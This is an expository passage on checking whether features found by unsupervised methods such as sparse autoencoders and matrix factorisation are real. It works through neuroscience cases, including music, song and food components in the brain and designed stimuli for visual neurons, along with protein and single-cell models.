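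They treated each change in a transistor's state as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. Some transistors had strong tuning curves, although none is dedicated to brightness. The processor carries out general instructions, and its transistors relate to the picture only indirectly, through the program the chip is running. An experimenter who found the same tuning in neurons might have called them brightness cells.

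Removing transistors one at a time was no more revealing. Some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording point out that such a transistor is more likely to be part of a basic operation that only that game happened to need than to be specific to the game itself.

They also used an unsupervised method, non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. One component followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the memory between reading and writing. The method would pass a positive control, since it recovered real signals that the designers had built in. However, someone who didn't already know how the chip worked would have had trouble recognising that these two components were important, and the components don't explain how the processor adds two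 numbers or chooses its next instruction.

Methods that fail on the chip might work better on the brain, because the two differ in several ways. The brain has no central clock like the one that keeps the chip's activity in step. It also has many kinds of neuron, whose differences give physiologists useful clues, while the chip has very few kinds of transistor. Finally, engineers had no reason to give the chip much spare capacity, so losing one transistor can stop it, whereas a brain can usually lose a neuron with no visible effect.

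The choice of pixel brightness is also open to criticism. Physiologists chose orientation for V1 only after spots of light had worked badly, and they confirmed it with many kinds of stimuli. A neuroscientist studying the chip might likewise have moved on from brightness to something better, such as the instruction being executed. Jonas and Kording acknowledge many of the differences between chips and brains, but note that the processor is far simpler than a brain and that they had complete data, both of which should have made it easier to understand. Their result shows that a strong tuning curve can be perfectly reproducible and still give the wrong idea of what a unit does. It doesn't cast doubt on orientation tuning in V1, which rests on much more than a single correlation.

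## Testing features that have no known counterpart

Counting how many learned features match known properties doesn't reveal how many of the unmatched ones are real. Suppose an SAE returns 2,000 latents, 600 match known properties, and none of those matches is false. If the known properties cover a fraction $c$ of the real latents, the share of the other 1,400 that are real is

$$\frac{600}{1400}\times\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

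The share of unmatched latents that are real depends on $c$, which nobody knows for any brain area. The share is 29% if $c = 0.6$ and 100% if $c = 0.3$.

Researchers use the known features to check that the data and method can recover real features, then test the new feature another way, such as with new stimuli, new people or a different recording instrument. The second step is necessary because known features tend to be strong, which is partly why physiologists found them first. A method that recovers strong features correctly can still get weak ones wrong.

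### Components for speech, music and song

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, and each voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, tried to separate the populations mixed together in each voxel. They played 165 everyday sounds to ten people and recorded 11,065 voxels in the auditory cortex. They then approximated the table of responses, $D$, as

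$$D \approx RW,$$

where $R$ holds each component's response to each sound and $W$ holds each component's contribution to each voxel. Many pairs of $R$ and $W$ give the same product. The researchers chose the pair whose weights were least like a bell curve, because adding independent quantities together usually makes the result more like one. The algorithm had no information about what the sounds were or where the voxels lay.

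Six components explained more than 80% of the repeatable variance, and further components mostly fitted noise. One of the six responded most to low frequencies and another to high frequencies. They lay in the matching parts of the primary auditory cortex, which the researchers had mapped separately with pure tones. These two components served as the positive control. A third component followed rapid changes in sound, and a fourth followed pitch. Standard acoustic measures explained between 67% and 86% of the variance in these four.

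One of the last two components responded to speech and the other to music, and acoustic measures did not explain their selectivity. Foreign speech drove the speech component at least as strongly as the listeners' native English. Of the 30 sounds that drove the music component most, 28 were music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

The music component needed further testing because it was hard to see without the decomposition. In the 10% of voxels where it was most significant, it accounted for only about half of the total weight. The corresponding figure for speech was 70%. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore kept $W$ fixed and played the same listeners new recordings of speech and music, some intact and some with short segments rearranged. With fixed weights, one can estimate the components' responses to new sounds by least squares:

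$$R_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{new}}W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}.$$

The speech component responded less to scrambled speech, and the music component less to scrambled music. The other four components hardly changed. This supports the two labels, although it doesn't test whether other people have the same components.

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, repeated the experiment using implanted electrodes. They played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons, and analysed the 272 electrodes that responded reliably. They used a new decomposition that constrained responses to be non-negative, sparse and smooth over time. They again found components for frequency, speech and music, and also one that responded almost exclusively to singing.

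The song component's response to sung music was larger than the sum of its responses to speech and instrumental music. Combining a speech component with a music component wouldn't produce this pattern, because the combination would also respond to speech alone.

The researchers then looked for the same selectivity in single electrodes, choosing electrodes with one part of the data and measuring their responses with the rest. They found 173 electrodes selective for speech, 11 for music and 7 for song. The song electrodes came from three patients. Removing the seven song electrodes left the song component almost unchanged. When the researchers removed all the data from those three patients, the unsupervised method no longer found the song component. A regression given labels for which sounds contained singing still found it, so the unsupervised method had missed a signal that was present. The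 same regression found no song selectivity in standard acoustic features or in the 2015 components, which makes it unlikely that the labels alone produced the result.

Ten of the patients also heard 36 new natural sounds, along with synthetic sounds that had similar frequency and modulation statistics. The song component responded to natural singing but hardly at all to the synthetic versions. However, only two of the new sounds contained singing. All the singing in the original set had instrumental backing, so the component might need a voice and instruments together. Recordings of people singing without instruments would help to test this.

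Another intracranial study provides evidence against whole regions devoted to music, but small selective populations could still exist within regions. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* reports that, for high-frequency activity in 18 patients, speech and music shared most regions. But it counted a region as selective in a patient only if every channel there responded selectively to the same category, so a region with one music channel and one speech channel counted as shared. Seven song electrodes scattered among others would not be detected under this rule.

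### The food component

Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, used a similar strategy for vision. They analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed thousands of photographs. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to responses in the ventral visual pathway, which helps people recognise what they see, and found about 20 components per person, five of which recurred consistently.

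Four of the five components responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, for which selective regions were already known, so Khosla and colleagues treated them as positive controls. The fifth responded to food. They first found the food component in four participants. They then publicly registered their methods and hypotheses, which limited their freedom to adjust the analysis, and confirmed the result in the other four.

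Food in photographs is often round, textured and warm in colour, so the component might have responded to any of these. After the researchers accounted for such visual properties, its response still correlated at 0.58 with how prominent people judged the food to be. After they accounted for food, its correlation with warm object colours was 0.16. The component also responded more to food in cool colours than to other things in warm colours, and more to food than to non-food images that an image network represented similarly to the food images.

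Khosla and colleagues then trained a network to predict the component's response to any image. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with responses to photographs left out of training. Of about 1.2 million further images, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all contained food, even when the images were in greyscale. This test covers many more images, but it adds less evidence about the brain than one might expect from its size. If food in the training photographs usually came with plates and tables, the network could have learned to rely on those as well as the food.

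*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found food selectivity in the Natural Scenes Dataset and confirmed it in a separate fMRI test with greyscale food images. A third paper reported it from the same dataset. The three analyses of that dataset are not independent replications, because they use the same eight people and the same collection of photographs.

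Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned six new people. They used 50 of the original photographs to estimate each voxel's weight in the food component, then measured the component's response to other images:

| Images | Stronger response to food? |
|---|---|
| Other photographs from the original dataset | Yes, with similar responses in greyscale |
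| Tabletops and other scenes within reach | Yes, but by less |
| Single objects on a white background | No significant difference found |

The component appeared in roughly the same part of the cortex in the new participants, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the original scans. The label "food" may still be too broad, since the response seems to depend on the surroundings. A sample of six could also have missed a small effect for isolated objects. The original controls varied colour and shape but used only natural photographs, where food rarely appears without surroundings.

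### Automatic explanations in BrainExplore

Designing new stimuli for one component is manageable, but an SAE can return thousands of components. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) automated the process of explaining them. They used SAEs and several older methods to decompose each visual region's fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset, then collected the photographs that most activated each resulting pattern.

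For the most promising patterns, a vision-language model captioned the photographs and a language model suggested what they had in common. Merging similar suggestions gave a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. A vision-language model then judged which concepts applied to each photograph and checked every positive answer a second time. The score for pattern $p$ and concept $h$ is

$$\text{score}(p,h) = a_h\,\frac{\text{number of top images showing } h}{\text{number of top images}},$$

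where the top images are the 0.2% that activate the pattern most. The factor $a_h$ raises the scores of rare concepts by up to two times. Wasserman and colleagues used half of the images to choose a concept for each pattern and the other half to score the choice, which avoids double dipping.

They also expanded the data with about 120,000 images that no participant had seen, using a network to predict the fMRI responses. The table gives the average number of concepts per person for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5:

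| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

As a check, the researchers scored the average activity of whole regions. As expected, face regions aligned with people and faces, scene regions with places, and word regions with text. This supports the scoring procedure, but it doesn't test the individual patterns, because averaging a region bypasses the decomposition.

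A score above 0.5 can depend on very few images. Each person saw about 10,000 photographs, so the top 0.2% of one half contains about ten. If a rare concept applies to three of them, the score on measured responses can reach 0.6. The score also resembles precision and ignores recall, so a pattern labelled "soccer" might not respond to most pictures of soccer.

Having more candidate patterns makes it easier to find one for each concept. The SAEs produced about 9,000 patterns above the threshold and ICA only 226, yet the two methods covered similar numbers of concepts. The number of candidates alone doesn't explain the SAEs' advantage over single voxels, because there were about 40,000 voxels. Shuffling the pairing of photographs with responses and repeating the whole search would show how many concepts pass by chance.

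The predicted responses are harder to interpret. They have no scanner noise, which should help any decomposition, but they contain only what the prediction network computes from an image. If that network groups pictures by concept, some of the patterns may reflect its organisation. The paper defines the final score as the average of the scores on measured and predicted responses, so 0.2 on measured responses and 0.8 on predicted ones would give 0.5. Wasserman and colleagues say they also validate each explanation on measured responses.

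Agreement between people also needs to be compared with chance. In a face-processing region at the back of the brain, pairs of people shared 69% of the interpretable concepts on average, but this was not significantly above chance. In a body-selective region, all eight people shared 61% of the interpretable concepts, which was significantly above chance.

Voxel positions provide a different kind of check because the decompositions did not use them. The SAE patterns looked more compact on the cortex than those from ICA, as might be expected if neurons with similar preferences are close together. But blood vessels and head movements can also produce compact patterns in fMRI, so the evidence would be more convincing if each pattern appeared in a similar place in different people.

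Wasserman and colleagues say that only targeted experiments can confirm the new representations. For example, a pattern labelled "soccer" might respond to grass instead. Showing one image of a ball on a white background and another of an empty field would test this, as Fang and colleagues did for the food component.

### Reading head direction during sleep

Sometimes there is no stimulus to change. Head-direction cells fire when an animal faces a particular way. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings of these cells in mice without using the animals' behaviour. They treated the activity of all the recorded cells at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. The points from an awake mouse formed a ring. They fitted a curve to the ring and used the position on the curve, $\varphi$, as the decoded variable.

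The shape of the ring doesn't reveal which point means north or which way round is clockwise. To compare $\varphi$ with the measured head direction $\theta$, one has to choose a sign and an offset:

$$\theta \approx \pm\varphi + \varphi_0.$$

After this choice, the two matched closely. Adjusting only a sign and one offset is unlikely to produce a close match by chance, so this match is much stronger evidence than one obtained by training a decoder on the measured angles.

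The waking data served as the positive control for sleep. During rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the mouse's head does not turn with the signal, the activity stayed on the same ring and moved around it. No behaviour can confirm the decoded direction then, so the evidence for it is that the cells keep the same relations to one another as in waking. A further test would be to estimate the angle from all but one of the cells, then use the remaining cell's waking tuning curve to predict its firing. In non-REM sleep, the activity also left the ring, which makes a decoded angle less trustworthy.

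Chaudhuri and colleagues already had reason to expect a ring in this circuit. In an unfamiliar circuit, a ring would show only that the encoded variable is circular. Orientation in V1 would also form a ring, and time of day could too.

### Designing a stimulus and showing it to the neuron

In vision, a model can suggest stimuli that no experimenter would have thought of. Walker and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in mouse V1, trained a network to predict their responses to photographs, and used it to design an image for each neuron. The design starts from noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the predicted response $f(x)$:

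$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

with a small step size $\eta$ and a limit on contrast. The result is called the most exciting input. The researchers then showed these images to the same neurons. This last step is essential because the procedure also exploits the network's mistakes, and could produce an image that excites the network but not the neuron.

The images drove the neurons better than control stimuli did. Many contained complex spatial patterns instead of the simple stripes of a Gabor function, which researchers had commonly assumed drove V1 neurons best. An experimenter who used only gratings would have measured a real orientation preference in such a neuron and missed its preferred pattern.

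Researchers later ran a similar experiment in macaque V4, a visual area beyond V1. Within a day, they recorded neurons, trained a model, used it to design images and showed these to the same neurons. They also used the model to choose, from 5,000 natural image patches, the seven it predicted would excite each neuron most, matched to the designed image in size, position and contrast. In 55 neurons from one monkey, the designed images evoked stronger responses on average than these patches. The researchers chose the neurons that their model predicted best, so the success rate for all V4 neurons would probably be lower.

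### Bipartite invariance and high-low frequency detectors

The image that most excites a neuron doesn't show which of its details matter. In their work on bipartite invariance in mouse V1, Ding and colleagues searched for sets of images that all excited the same neuron but differed from one another as much as possible. They then confirmed in living mice that the images excited the neurons as intended.

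These receptive fields had two parts. In one part, the neuron required a particular pattern in a fixed position, as a simple cell does. In the other, it responded to a texture even when the texture shifted, as a complex cell does. In natural images that strongly excited these neurons, the division between the parts tended to follow object boundaries where the spatial frequency changed.

These mouse neurons resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which may help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The detectors therefore have a possible biological counterpart and may not be just a quirk of an image classifier. The match is only partial, because the artificial units were identified by the difference in frequency and the mouse neurons by their tolerance of shifts in texture position. To test the connection directly, one could show both the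 same boundaries and vary the frequency difference and texture position separately.

### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressive feature

Most of these searches find only what excites a unit. Researchers studying macaque V1 and V4 also looked for the images that produced the weakest responses. They trained digital twins on several hundred neurons in each area and screened 1.2 million photographs for each neuron.

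Many of the neurons had a substantial firing rate even when the screen was grey. For these neurons, the most suppressive images resembled one another about as much as the most exciting images did. The suppressive feature often differed from the preferred one by more than a 90-degree rotation. It could differ in spatial frequency, texture or several properties at once. By contrast, the least exciting images for a simulated simple cell were shifted versions of its preferred pattern, while those for a simulated complex cell had little in common with one another.

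Recorded responses supported part of this. Neurons with graded responses usually fired below their baseline to the image in a small test set that the models predicted would drive them least. Separately trained models also gave similar predictions about which images were suppressive, and for V4 the second model had a different architecture. Similar patterns appeared in mice. But the researchers had not yet shown the animals the synthetic images designed to suppress each neuron, so this evidence is weaker than that for the most exciting inputs.

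Such neurons create a problem for one-to-one matching. Suppose a neuron's response is $b + u - v$, where $b$ is its baseline and $u$ and $v$ are independent features with equal variance. A perfect SAE would give each feature its own latent, because a standard latent can't be negative. The best latent would then correlate with the neuron at only

$$\frac{\text{var}(u)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(u)}\sqrt{\text{var}(u)+\text{var}(v)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

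even with no noise. A description based only on the top images would leave out $v$ entirely.

### Missing entries in protein databases

Biologists have catalogued far more properties of proteins than of neurons, so the problem of an incomplete reference is easier to study in proteins. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. InterPLM, by Simon and Zou, trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2, and compared the latents with annotations in the Swiss-Prot database. The annotations mark parts of a protein, such as binding sites and functional sections called domains.

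The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

InterPLM calculates precision for individual amino acids but counts a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it. This suits latents that mark only one end of a domain, but it also lets a latent reach full recall while covering very little of each domain. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched known concepts, covering up to 143 of them. The model's own neurons did much worse, with up to 46 matches covering 15 concepts.

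An incomplete database lowers the measured precision of a good latent. If a latent fires only at real binding sites but the database lists just 70% of them, its measured precision is 0.7. The apparent false positives may be real sites that the database is missing. In one InterPLM example, a latent for a short sequence motif called the Nudix box also fired on a protein where Swiss-Prot did not list the motif but another database did.

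This helps in choosing what to check next, but a second database may rely on similar sequence comparisons, so a laboratory test of the protein's function would be more independent. InterPLM also uses a language model to describe latents that match no annotation, and tests whether the descriptions predict activation on other proteins. A successful prediction shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the pattern has a biological function.

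### Causal tests in models of single cells

A match with a database also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on gene activity measurements from millions of individual cells. A researcher trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both networks and found more than 107,000 latents. In each layer, between 29% and 59% of the latents matched entries in biological databases. He then removed individual latents and measured the effect on latents in later layers.

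The first round of these tests used 30 latents, and the selection favoured annotated ones. A later round covered all 4,065 active latents in one Geneformer layer. Of the 20 with the most connections to later latents, eight had no annotation. Testing only annotated latents would have missed a large part of what the model depends on.

In the first round, about half of the links between annotated latents were between latents that shared a database term. Some terms cover many genes, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for randomly paired latents. In another test, amplifying certain latents in the last layer moved the model's representation of a cell towards a more mature state.

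These interventions change only the model. Biologists can switch off individual genes in living cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes, and large collections of such experiments exist. A latent that predicted experimental results the model had not seen would be supported by evidence from outside the model. The same researcher reports that at least the previous generation of these models did not learn which genes regulate which, so a latent can have a strong causal effect inside the model without corresponding to a cause in the cell.
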